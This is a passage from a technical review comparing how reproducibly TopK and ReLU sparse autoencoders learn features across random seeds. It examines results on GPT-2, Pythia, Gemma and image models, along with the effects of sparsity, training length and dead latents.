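The preprint and the conference paper report the same scores to four decimal places, so they count as one set of experiments. The code is public, which makes it practical for another group to rerun them. Song and colleagues report that matching the largest dictionaries took only a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. Training the SAEs takes longer, up to two days each on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

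A score of 0.8 has not become the usual summary of how SAEs behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, cites Paulo and Belrose in reporting that often fewer than 50% of features survive a change of seed. That estimate does not separate TopK from ReLU. The review also makes Song and colleagues' main recommendation, that anyone evaluating an SAE should report its stability across seeds next to its reconstruction loss.

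## Experiments in which ReLU dictionaries agree more

According to Paulo and Belrose, two early papers on GPT-2 small found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. Both papers used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and neither compared their reproducibility across seeds with that of TopK SAEs.

### Early results on GPT-2

Dan Braun and colleagues wrote one of the two papers, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained a ReLU SAE with 46,080 latents on the residual stream at layer 6. About 26,000 latents were still alive at the end of training, and L0 was 69. They then trained a second SAE with another seed, found each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, and plotted the cosine similarities, concluding that the two runs had learned similar features. The 90% figure is Paulo and Belrose's,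 since Braun and colleagues give no percentage.

The main proposal in the same paper is to train SAEs end to end. The SAE's output replaces the activation inside GPT-2, and training minimizes the change in the model's next-token predictions instead of the reconstruction error. These SAEs also had a ReLU and an L1 penalty, but two seeds gave quite different features. The seeds agreed when Braun and colleagues added a term that kept the activations of later layers close to the original ones. A ReLU with an L1 penalty is therefore not enough for repeatable dictionaries. The training target also has to rule out most alternative dictionaries, and matching the model's predictions seems to leave many possible.

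Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 at layer 8, with 768 to 98,304 latents and an L0 between 35 and 44. Their main experiments varied the width, not the seed, and the dictionaries differed a lot across widths. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. So even if SAEs of one width agree well across seeds, their labels may not carry over to a wider SAE.

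Leask and colleagues are also the source of the 0.7 cosine threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues use. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents whose best match in the smaller SAE had a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the error, because they added something the smaller SAE lacked. Latents above 0.7 tended to raise it, because the SAE was now adding the same contribution twice. This justifies the threshold in practice on GPT-2, but for two Gemma Scope SAEs they chose 0.4.

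### Forcing TopK dictionaries to agree

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) used only TopK SAEs in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained several at once and added a loss penalty for dissimilar dictionaries, based on one minus the mean maximum cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs. They also restarted an SAE from new random weights if too many of its latents stayed inactive early in training.

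Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together on the first feedforward layer of GPT-2, each with a different $k$. Joint training lowered the reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at $k = 6$ but raised it from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at $k = 30$. Paulo and Belrose take the method as a hint that TopK SAEs may not agree enough by themselves. The hint is weak because Marks and colleagues trained no ReLU SAEs, and a gain from forced agreement at small $k$ does not measure how much the dictionaries would otherwise have differed.

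Their test on synthetic data is more useful here because it checks whether latents that agree across runs match true features. They generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions and trained two ordinary TopK SAEs on it. Latents with a close match in the other SAE tended to be close to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE also had a small cluster of rarely active latents, about 15 in some runs and 5 in others, that matched well across runs and resembled no true feature. Part of a high agreement score can therefore come from directions that training produces every time but that are not in the data.

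### TopK dictionaries on Pythia

Paulo and Belrose studied TopK SAEs first and in most detail. They trained the two Pythia SAEs that shared 42% of their latents on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, 16 times as many as Song and colleagues used.

An earlier post by EleutherAI reports 53% for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same model, layer, width, number of tokens and definition of a shared latent. The paper does not explain the change. It may be due to $k$, which affects the overlap, but neither text gives its value for this pair of SAEs. Since the same research group got results 11 percentage points apart, a gap of that size between two different groups would not mean much.

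The nine-seed experiment shows that some latents reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none, a pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues later measured latent by latent. If each latent independently had a 42% chance of matching one in each other run, about 1% ($0.58^8$) would have no match in any of the eight other runs, but Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% had none.

Paulo and Belrose also checked whether the latents that don't reappear in other runs are meaningless. They used automatic interpretation, in which Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, described each latent and tested the description on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that do not. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. For example, the description of one latent,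 which responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words.

A researcher who labels a single TopK SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that an SAE trained with another seed would have learned. The Pythia experiments use only TopK SAEs, so they do not test whether a ReLU SAE would miss fewer.

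Overlap also depends on where in the model the SAE is trained. On Pythia, it was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. On GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, SAEs trained on feedforward outputs overlapped more than SAEs trained on the residual stream, but on Pythia they did not. Song and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues both used the residual stream, so the 42% is not directly comparable with either group's scores.

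### The 30% figure from Llama

Paulo and Belrose report their lowest overlap, 30%, for two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, which has 50 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M. These SAEs had roughly as many latents per input dimension as those on the smaller models, but more latents in total. Overlap also fell on Pythia as the number of latents grew, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale.

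The Llama SAEs use TopK, although Song and colleagues' preprint says they use ReLU. The wording of Paulo and Belrose's own preprint may have caused the mistake. Its methods section never names the activation function of the main SAEs, and its sentence about the low overlap on Llama comes directly after one about ReLU and gated SAEs. The conference version gives the TopK formula in the methods section and calls the Llama dictionaries "TopK SAEs".

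The 30% figure and Song and colleagues' 0.8 are therefore both for TopK SAEs, though they come from different measures, models and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose report no ReLU SAE on Llama, so we can't tell from their work whether ReLU would have reproduced better there.

### Paulo and Belrose's comparison on GPT-2

They compared activation functions on GPT-2 by training TopK SAEs, ReLU SAEs and gated SAEs, a variant that computes separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is. The ReLU and gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, had more overlap between seeds than the TopK SAEs. EleutherAI had already speculated in its post that this might happen, reasoning that ReLU SAEs optimize less aggressively for sparsity.

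This is the result most often contrasted with Song and colleagues' finding. Paulo and Belrose present it as a plot and give no percentages in the text. According to the abstract, TopK SAEs depended more on the seed even after controlling for sparsity, but Paulo and Belrose don't explain how they controlled for it. They might have tuned $\lambda$ until the ReLU SAEs reached the same L0 as the TopK SAEs, or compared the designs over a range of L0 values. They also omit the L0 and explained variance of the SAEs in this comparison. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the direction of the difference on GPT-2, but it can't show how large the difference is or how much reconstruction quality is lost for the higher agreement.

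Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAEs in early reports of over 90% overlap were smaller than their own and used ReLU. Size does not convincingly explain Braun and colleagues' result. Their dictionary had 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the main Pythia experiment, and even the 26,000 that stayed alive are not far below that. The activation function is the more likely reason, though the early papers also used different ways of counting a match.

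### Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison

Gerasimov and colleagues report the numbers missing from Paulo and Belrose's comparison. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, using 1 billion tokens from FineWeb, a large web text dataset. They used an auxiliary loss for latents that had not activated for more than 20 batches in a row. The 96 TopK SAEs in the main experiment have $k = 64$.

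They then compared several types of SAE on the same layer and at the same width. These are the ReLU and TopK results at similar sparsity, with the same 95% and 5% limits for stable and unstable latents. The last column is the remainder:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 18.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 38.0% |
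| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% | 23.0% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 38.3% |

At an L0 just above 60, about 13,300 of the 16,384 ReLU latents are stable, compared with about 8,600 of the TopK latents. Only about 50 ReLU latents are unstable, compared with about 1,600 for TopK. Someone who labelled a whole dictionary and then had to retrain it would keep about 4,700 more labels with the ReLU SAE. The gap is nearly the same in the second pair, where the ReLU SAE has slightly more active latents than the TopK SAE.

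The ReLU SAE is more stable across seeds but reconstructs less accurately, leaving 16.7% of the variance unexplained compared with 10.8% for the TopK SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between stability and reconstruction. Because the two SAEs have the same L0 but different reconstruction error, a comparison at equal explained variance could come out differently.

The fraction of stable latents is 28.8 percentage points higher for ReLU than for TopK. About two-thirds of that gap, 19.3 points, comes from latents that reappear in some runs but not others. The other 9.5 points come from unstable latents, which almost never reappear, though the paper's title and most of its analysis concern this group.

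### How many runs the ReLU results rest on

Gerasimov and colleagues do not say how many ReLU SAEs they trained. They trained 96 SAEs in the main TopK setting, and 21 per layer for a separate plot of TopK SAEs across the layers of GPT-2. The number of SAEs matters because more latents pass as stable by luck when there are fewer comparisons. A latent that reappears 90% of the time would pass about 3% of the time with 95 comparisons, but 59% of the time with 5.

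If the ReLU results came from only a few runs and the TopK results from 96, this effect would inflate the stable fraction for ReLU. It would also tend to inflate the unstable fraction, since a latent that reappears 10% of the time would often miss all 5 comparisons. But the unstable fraction for ReLU is only 0.3%. A shortage of runs could account for some of the 81%, but not for the near absence of unstable latents.

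The TopK numbers also vary a little within the paper. The TopK SAE on GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents has 52.2% stable latents and 9.8% unstable ones in the comparison of SAE types, but 44.7% and 8.0% in a separate table that covers several layers and widths. The settings appear to be the same, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not comment on the difference. It is much smaller than the gap between ReLU and TopK, but it suggests that the stable fractions are accurate only to within several points.

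### What the unstable latents contribute

The higher stability of ReLU SAEs matters more if the unstable latents, the ones TopK fails to reproduce, are important. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching off latents in their TopK SAEs. Unstable latents activate on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Removing the unstable latents changed the explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more, even though there were fewer of them. The pattern was the same for GPT-2's next-token predictions when they replaced its activations with the damaged reconstructions.

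Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. A language model wrote a short description of each latent, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. Unstable latents typically respond to words that begin with certain letters, such as "Tro" or "wr", while stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

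The TopK latents that disappear under a new seed have little effect individually and mostly track spelling, so ReLU's advantage is smaller in practice than a count of unstable latents suggests. However, the tests did not cover the middle group, which accounts for most of the difference between the designs. They also did not cover ReLU SAEs, so they cannot show whether the extra stable latents in a ReLU dictionary are useful or respond to equally trivial patterns.

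### The conflict is mostly about ReLU

The two sides' results for TopK are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, a latent had a match above 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs on average. Song and colleagues found that 83% of TopK pairs on Pythia had a cosine similarity above 0.58. The thresholds, models and matching rules differ, but in both cases most latents recur across runs and a substantial minority do not. Both groups also trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. There, Gerasimov and colleagues count 48.2% of latents as stable and only 2.4% as unstable, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' PW-MCC of 0.79.

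The ReLU results are much harder to reconcile. If 81% of latents reappear in at least 95% of runs, then in an average comparison at least 77% of latents have a neighbour with a cosine of 0.7 or more. The mean cosine to the nearest neighbour must therefore be at least 0.54, even if every other latent had a cosine of zero. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Pythia scored 0.474, and many of their matched pairs had a cosine near zero. One-to-one matching can give a lower score than nearest-neighbour matching, but the effect would have to be very large to produce so many pairs near zero. It is more likely that the two groups' ReLU SAEs really are different.

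Several differences in setup could explain why Song and colleagues got a different result. They trained on half as many tokens, from a different text collection, and scored the ReLU SAE with the strongest L1 penalty they had tried. The model may also matter, since the studies that found ReLU dictionaries stable, or more stable than TopK ones, all used GPT-2, whereas Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma 2. None of these groups compared the two designs on both GPT-2 and one of the other models, so it is unclear from the published results how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the training recipe.

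## Sparsity, reconstruction and tuning as reasons for the opposite results

Song and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on Pythia, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained them on GPT-2. Both sets of SAEs have the same number of latents and the same input dimension, but the Pythia SAEs reproduce poorly and the GPT-2 SAEs reproduce very well. Some other difference between the studies must explain this. The column for Paulo and Belrose describes their comparison of activation functions on GPT-2, not their main experiments on Pythia.

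| | Song and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 160M; Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Residual stream, layer 8; layer 12 | Unstated for this comparison | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Latents | 16,384; 65,536 | 36 per input dimension, about 27,600 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 500 million | Unstated for GPT-2 | 1 billion |
| Seeds | 3; 2 | Unstated for this comparison | 96 for the main TopK SAE |
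| TopK L0 | 20; 80 | Unstated | 32 to 80 |
| ReLU L0 | Unstated | Controlled, value unstated | 62 and 91 |
| Measure | PW-MCC | Shared fraction | Stable and unstable fractions |
| Tuning rule | Highest PW-MCC of six settings | Unstated | Several settings, each with its explained variance |
| Dead latents | No auxiliary loss for TopK | Encoder and decoder start as transposes | Auxiliary loss |

### Width, site and number of seeds

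Dictionary width and the site in the model are unlikely to explain the opposite results. Song and colleagues, working on Pythia, and Gerasimov and colleagues, working on GPT-2, both used the 768-dimensional residual stream of a 12-layer model, a little past its midpoint. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were wider, which may have lowered their TopK scores, but ReLU also reproduced better than TopK in Gerasimov and colleagues' narrower dictionaries.

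The small number of seeds in Song and colleagues' work is also unlikely to matter, because an average over thousands of latents varies little between pairs of runs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this. It replaces the SAE's encoder with an optimization that finds a sparse set of latent values for each input separately, and it measures agreement as PW-MCC does but without the absolute value. In an ablation with eight configurations, each trained from three seeds, the standard deviation of the agreement score rounded to 0.00 for all eight. This method is not an ordinary SAE, but nothing suggests that the average would be much noisier for one.

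### Settings at the edge of the grid

On Pythia, Song and colleagues got their best results for both designs at the sparsest settings they tried, so a stronger penalty might have improved the ReLU SAE and a $k$ below 20 might have improved TopK. The ReLU grid may also have covered a much narrower range of sparsity, since $\lambda$ varied by a factor of 5 and $k$ by a factor of 32, but the relation between $\lambda$ and L0 depends on the model. The ReLU SAE's score would have to rise by 0.344 to match the best TopK score.

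On Gemma, TopK did best at $k = 80$ and ReLU at $\lambda = 0.03$, and the grids included higher and lower values of each. TopK still led by 0.218. The limits of the grids might affect the size of the gap on Pythia, but they can't explain the gap on Gemma.

Choosing settings by PW-MCC also risks selecting too small a $k$. Song and colleagues warn that when agreement is high but reconstruction is poor, $k$ may be so small that the SAE finds the same features each time but misses many others. This could apply to the Pythia SAE with their highest PW-MCC, which used the smallest $k$ they tried. Its explained variance would show whether it does.

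### Equal sparsity and equal reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison has the opposite weakness. At equal L0, their TopK SAE reconstructs the activations better than their ReLU SAE, so the ReLU SAE might be more stable simply because it reconstructs less of them. Their results include a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE with nearly equal explained variance, so this can be checked.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
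|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |

With reconstruction roughly matched, ReLU still leads by 14.5 points, about half its 28.8-point lead at equal L0. This comparison slightly favors ReLU because the TopK SAE still reconstructs a little better. Between $k = 32$ and $k = 48$, TopK gains 0.020 in explained variance and loses 5.9 points of stability. At that rate, a TopK SAE with an explained variance of exactly 0.856 would have about 64% stable latents, and ReLU would lead by about 13 points.

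A margin of 13 points is less secure than one of 29, because Gerasimov and colleagues' tables differ by 7.5 points and the number of ReLU runs is unknown. But ReLU also has far fewer unstable latents here, which a shortage of runs would not explain, so the direction of the result looks reliable on GPT-2.

The ReLU SAE needs 91 active latents per token to match the reconstruction of the TopK SAE, which uses 32. Someone who explains the model's activation on one token by its active latents therefore has almost three times as many to read, even if more of their labels would still apply after retraining.

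The same results suggest that a TopK SAE need not be as unstable as the ordinary ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once. With 64 active latents, it had 71.6% stable latents and an explained variance of 0.876. An ordinary TopK SAE with $k = 48$ had nearly the same explained variance, 0.882, but only 56.0% stable latents. Changing what the dictionary must reconstruct therefore raised stability by about 16 points. BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, had almost the same stability and explained variance as TopK.

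Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary from several TopK runs. They pooled the decoder columns, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE was close to the ordinary one in explained variance. A stable dictionary that reconstructs well therefore exists for these activations, but a single TopK run does not produce it. They caution that the method needs several trained SAEs to start from, so it doesn't show that one training run could reach the same result without drawbacks.

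### Agreement falls as k grows

The choice of $k$ is an obvious possible reason for the opposite results, since Song and colleagues' best TopK SAE on Pythia has $k = 20$ and Gerasimov and colleagues' main one has $k = 64$. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as $k$ rises on Pythia's feedforward outputs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same on Pythia 70M, a smaller model from the same family. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the 512-dimensional residual stream after layer 3, using three seeds and 1 billion tokens.

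| SAE | k | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 96 runs in the main setting | 32 | 61.9% |
| | 48 | 56.0% |
| | 64 | 52.2% |
| | 80 | 49.9% |
| Pythia 70M, 3 runs | 64 | 64.2% |
| | 128 | 55.7% |
| | 256 | 3.4% |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because Lim and colleagues call a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other runs, which is easier than reappearing in 95% of many runs. The trend is the same within each half. The collapse at $k = 256$ is partly a failure of training, since only 21.4% of latents were active often enough to count as live. But only about 16% of the live latents were stable, so inactive latents are not the whole cause. With $k$ at half the dimension of the activations, there are probably too many good ways to reconstruct each input for the constraint to determine a single dictionary.

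Paulo and Belrose argue that feature absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of seed dependence. In absorption, a specific latent, such as one for the word "lion", takes over inputs that a more general latent, such as one for words starting with L, should also respond to. Disagreement between seeds decreases with longer training, whereas earlier work found that absorption increases.

The real-data results differ from Song and colleagues' synthetic sweep, in which recovery peaked at the true number of active features and fell sharply below it. Agreement between runs showed no peak on GPT-2 down to $k = 32$, or on Pythia 160M down to $k = 20$. The typical token may have fewer than 20 active features, in which case the peak would be at a smaller $k$. Alternatively, an SAE with very few active latents may learn only the most prominent directions, which every run finds, so agreement would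 keep rising as the dictionary became less complete. The synthetic sweep could not show this because it measured recovery of the true features, not agreement between runs. Of these models, only Gemma showed a peak in agreement within the range tested, at $k = 80$.

A small $k$ therefore favors TopK, but probably not enough to match the ReLU SAE. On GPT-2, TopK's stable fraction falls by 2.3 points between $k = 64$ and $k = 80$, or 0.14 points for each added latent. The ReLU SAE loses 4.6 points between an L0 of 62 and 91, or 0.16 points per latent, so the gap hardly changes in this range. TopK improves faster as $k$ drops below 48, at 0.37 points per latent, and at that rate its stable fraction would be in the high 60s at $k = 20$. This is still below the ReLU SAE at either L0, even though the ReLU SAEs have three to five times as many active latents.

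The same argument limits how much of Song and colleagues' results an unequal L0 could explain. Their ReLU SAE may well have had more than 20 active latents per token, which would put it at a disadvantage. But if L0 affected ReLU SAEs on Pythia as it does on GPT-2, the ReLU SAE would need hundreds of active latents per token for its stability to fall from about 80% to well below TopK's. That seems unlikely, given that it was trained with the strongest of six penalties.

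### Training length

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main TopK SAE on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable fraction fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. At 1 billion tokens it was 8.0% in one of their tables and 9.8% in the other, so training on ten times as many tokens lowered it by at most about two percentage points. The stable fraction kept rising, but more and more slowly.

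Lim and colleagues found a steeper rise in stability over shorter training runs. They excluded latents that rarely activate and latents that match in only one of the other two runs. With $k = 64$, 15% of the remaining latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. With $k = 256$, almost none were stable at any training length, so more training did not compensate for a poor choice of $k$.

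Song and colleagues trained on half as many tokens as Gerasimov and colleagues, but they used smaller batches, of 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192. Their SAEs therefore received about 244,000 updates, compared with about 122,000 for Gerasimov and colleagues. The evidence doesn't settle whether tokens or updates matter more, so it's unclear whether Song and colleagues effectively trained for less time.

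These long-run measurements were all made on TopK SAEs. They suggest that, with more tokens, TopK would have scored at least as well in Song and colleagues' experiments, so a short training run is not a reason to doubt their TopK result. A ReLU SAE might catch up with longer training, but only if its agreement kept rising after TopK's had levelled off. On GPT-2, however, TopK's unstable fraction even after 10 billion tokens was far above the 0.3% that ReLU reached with a standard training budget.

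### A synthetic test that favours ReLU

Choi and colleagues ran a synthetic comparison that resolves some of the doubts about Song and colleagues' version. They used features with only positive values, which removes the problem with signs, and data with 768 dimensions instead of 8, which lowers the chance level to about 0.14. They generated a million inputs for each setting and trained every SAE from three seeds.

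The number of active features also varies from input to input in Choi and colleagues' data. Each feature is active independently with equal probability. On average 60 are active, with a standard deviation of nearly 8, so most inputs have between 45 and 75. Choi and colleagues' $k = 60$ matches the average but is slightly wrong for most inputs, whereas Song and colleagues' $k$ was exactly right for every input.

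The scores below are average cosines between the learned columns and the true directions after one-to-one matching.

| True directions | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

TopK and ReLU tie at 3,072 directions. Both get worse as the number of directions grows, but TopK fails much earlier. At 9,216 directions, TopK is not far above chance, while ReLU still recovers most of the dictionary. The ReLU SAEs ended with an L0 between 62 and 87, fairly close to the true average of 60, so they did not recover more by using far more latents.

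Even in the tied case, the ReLU SAE reconstructed its inputs less well, explaining 0.66 of the variance compared with 0.81 for TopK. An SAE can therefore have an almost perfect dictionary and still reconstruct less well than another SAE, which is another reason not to treat ReLU's lower explained variance on GPT-2 as proof of a worse dictionary.

Choi and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the data may explain why earlier synthetic studies reached opposite conclusions about whether SAEs recover true features. Their own results support this for the choice between TopK and ReLU, since TopK's lead in Song and colleagues' small synthetic problem does not carry over to their larger one. These tests don't show which result to expect in a language model, because nobody knows how many features its activations contain or how often each is active.

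### Image models and a test on both language models

Choi and colleagues also trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on real activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, all with 768 dimensions. They used three widths, three sparsity levels (L0 of about 32, 64 or 128) and three seeds for each setting. Because they trained both types of SAE on GPT-2 and Pythia at matched L0 and with the same training recipe, their results can show whether the ranking depends on the model.

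They use it to show that their own method does better than six kinds of SAE, and they don't rank ReLU against TopK in their discussion. They describe the two together, saying that their dictionaries agree less than those of the best other baseline but that their latents agree more in when they activate. The obvious place to look for a reversal between GPT-2 and Pythia is the appendix, which lists the scores for each model.

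On the image model CLIP, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128, roughly 4,000 of the ReLU SAE's latents (about a third) had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in the other two runs. On GPT-2, 76% to 81% of latents were stable. The higher L0 on CLIP probably accounts for some of the difference, and the two criteria are not identical. But an L1 penalty evidently does not guarantee a repeatable dictionary on every model.

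In an ablation, they tested a stripped-down version of their method, which keeps the L1 penalty but has no encoder, at an L0 of about 115 on two models. Agreement between runs was 0.84 on CLIP and 0.29 on Pythia 160M, where most latents never activated. Although this version is not a ReLU SAE, the same L1 objective gave a repeatable dictionary on CLIP but not on Pythia 160M, the model on which Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE also did badly.

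The 0.84 should be discounted because Choi and colleagues found that 9,270 of the 12,288 columns behind it were duplicates, meaning they point in nearly the same direction as another column. When they removed duplicates from a related version of the method, its agreement score fell. They also found that ReLU SAEs were among the designs with the most duplicates. If many of the stable ReLU latents on GPT-2 are near-copies of one another, the 81% overstates how many distinct features reappear. No published duplicate count for those SAEs rules this out.

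Results on image models don't yet show whether TopK or ReLU SAEs reproduce better across seeds. Choi and colleagues note that earlier work on consistency, including Fel and colleagues' study of archetypal SAEs on image models, used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, so the scores can't be compared directly.

### Which differences could reverse the ranking

On GPT-2, accounting for sparsity or reconstruction could not plausibly put TopK ahead. ReLU reproduces better at equal L0, at equal explained variance, and when it has almost three times as many active latents as TopK. Removing duplicates might narrow ReLU's lead at equal explained variance, and is the only check that could still reverse it. The number of seeds and the length of training seem to have too little effect to do so.

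On Pythia and Gemma, a wider grid of penalties could raise the ReLU scores. On Pythia, comparing the SAEs at equal explained variance could also lower the TopK score if the SAE with $k = 20$ reconstructs poorly. But these changes would have to close a gap of 0.2 to 0.3, which is larger than any effect of sparsity seen on GPT-2.

The model and the ReLU training recipe are the differences large enough to reverse the result, and their effects are hard to separate. An L1 penalty may suit GPT-2's activations better than Pythia's, or Song and colleagues' recipe may leave more ReLU latents unused than Gerasimov and colleagues' does. Training ReLU SAEs on Pythia with Gerasimov and colleagues' recipe, including the auxiliary loss, would distinguish these explanations. A PW-MCC near 0.8 would mean the recipe caused the opposite results, and one near 0.5 would mean the model did.

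## Dead latents

Song and colleagues attribute part of their ReLU SAEs' low score on Pythia to latents that never or almost never activate. If they are right, the low score may be due more to their particular training recipe than to the L1 penalty itself, because several known methods keep latents active.

### How a latent dies

In a ReLU SAE, the encoder bias of latent $i$ gets a gradient only from inputs that activate the latent. On each of these inputs the gradient is

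$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = \lambda - 2\,v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The first term always pushes the bias down. The second pushes it up if the reconstruction has too little of the direction $v_i$. Suppose the input contains an amount $c$ of that direction and no other latent covers it. The two terms then balance when the latent's value is $c - \lambda/2$. If $c$ is below $\lambda/2$ on every input, no positive value balances them, and the bias falls until the latent never activates. With $\lambda = 0.15$, as in the worked example, this happens to any latent whose $c$ is always below 0.075. A latent with a larger $c$ can also die if another latent already covers its direction and leaves little error to correct.

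Once the pre-activation is negative on every input, only a shift in the shared offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ could make the latent active again.

TopK has no penalty that steadily lowers the pre-activation of an unneeded latent. A TopK latent dies when at least $k$ others have larger pre-activations on every input. In the worked example, this happened to latent 3 on the single input. The ReLU threshold is always zero, but the TopK cut-off rises as other latents' pre-activations grow, so a latent can stop activating without any change in its own weights. It can also activate again if those pre-activations shrink.

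### Three remedies

Resampling, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used in their work on monosemanticity, replaces dead latents during training. The experimenter pauses training at intervals, finds the latents that have not activated for a long time, and picks inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Each dead latent's decoder column and encoder row are reset to point in the direction of one of these inputs. When training resumes, the latent activates at least on inputs similar to that one.

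Gao and colleagues apply their auxiliary loss at every training step. They compute the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$, select the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, and use only those to build a reconstruction $\hat{r}$ of the residual. They then add $\alpha\|r - \hat{r}\|_2^2$ to the loss, where $\alpha$ is a small weight. In the TopK half of the worked example, the residual is (0.3, 0.4). If latent 3 counted as dead, its pre-activation of 0.4 would give $\hat{r}$ = (0.24, 0.32), which leaves (0.06, 0.08). The derivative with respect to the latent's value is then −0.2 before multiplying by $\alpha$, so a training step raises the value.

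The method suits TopK better than ReLU because a dead TopK latent often has positive pre-activations that are too small to be among the top $k$. A dead ReLU latent has only negative pre-activations, so if the code applies ReLU before building $\hat{r}$, the latent contributes zero and still gets no gradient.

The third remedy is to initialize the encoder to the transpose of the decoder. Each latent's encoder row is then parallel to its decoder column, so every input that activates the latent has a positive component along the column (ignoring the offsets), and the latent is useful from the start. If the row and column pointed in unrelated directions, the column would point away from about half the inputs that activate the latent. Adding the column would make the reconstruction of those inputs worse, and the gradient would push the latent's activation down.

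### How many dead latents the Pythia score would need

A latent that dies early keeps a decoder column close to its random start. Its counterpart in another run started from different random weights, so the two match at about the chance level, roughly 0.1 for these dictionaries. If a share $\delta$ of the dictionary is dead, then

$$\text{PW-MCC} \approx (1 - \delta)\,m_{\text{live}} + 0.1\,\delta$$

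where $m_{\text{live}}$ is the average cosine of the live latents. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs scored 0.474 on Pythia. If their live latents agreed as well as the average TopK latent, at 0.818, then $\delta$ would be 0.344/0.718, or 48%. That is about 7,900 of the 16,384 latents. A chance level of 0.14 raises the share to 51%. On Gemma, where the gap is smaller, the same calculation gives 32%, or about 20,700 of 65,536 latents.

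A smaller dead share would explain only part of the gap:

| Dead share of the Pythia ReLU SAE | Average cosine its live latents would need |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.72 |
| 48% | 0.82 |

These figures assume that every dead latent matches at chance. A latent that dies late in training may keep a column that the other run has also learned, which would raise the required share further.

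Song and colleagues give no dead count for the ReLU SAE, so we can't check whether at least half of its latents were dead. They report that the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead latents than the TopK and gated ones, and they interpret the peak at zero in the ReLU histogram as a sign of "several dead features", which suggests far fewer than 8,000. They also count latents with very low activation rates as dead, though these still get some gradient.

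There is weak evidence that dead latents are not the whole explanation. A stronger penalty $\lambda$ should kill more latents, so if dead latents dominated the score, PW-MCC should have fallen as $\lambda$ rose. Instead, the ReLU SAE had its highest PW-MCC on Pythia at the strongest of the six penalties. The evidence is weak because live latents may have become more consistent at the same time and hidden the effect.

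Song and colleagues raised the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5,000 of about 244,000 training steps, which gives latents time to align with the data before the full penalty applies. They say their ReLU design includes practices meant to reduce dead latents.

### Agreement by activation frequency

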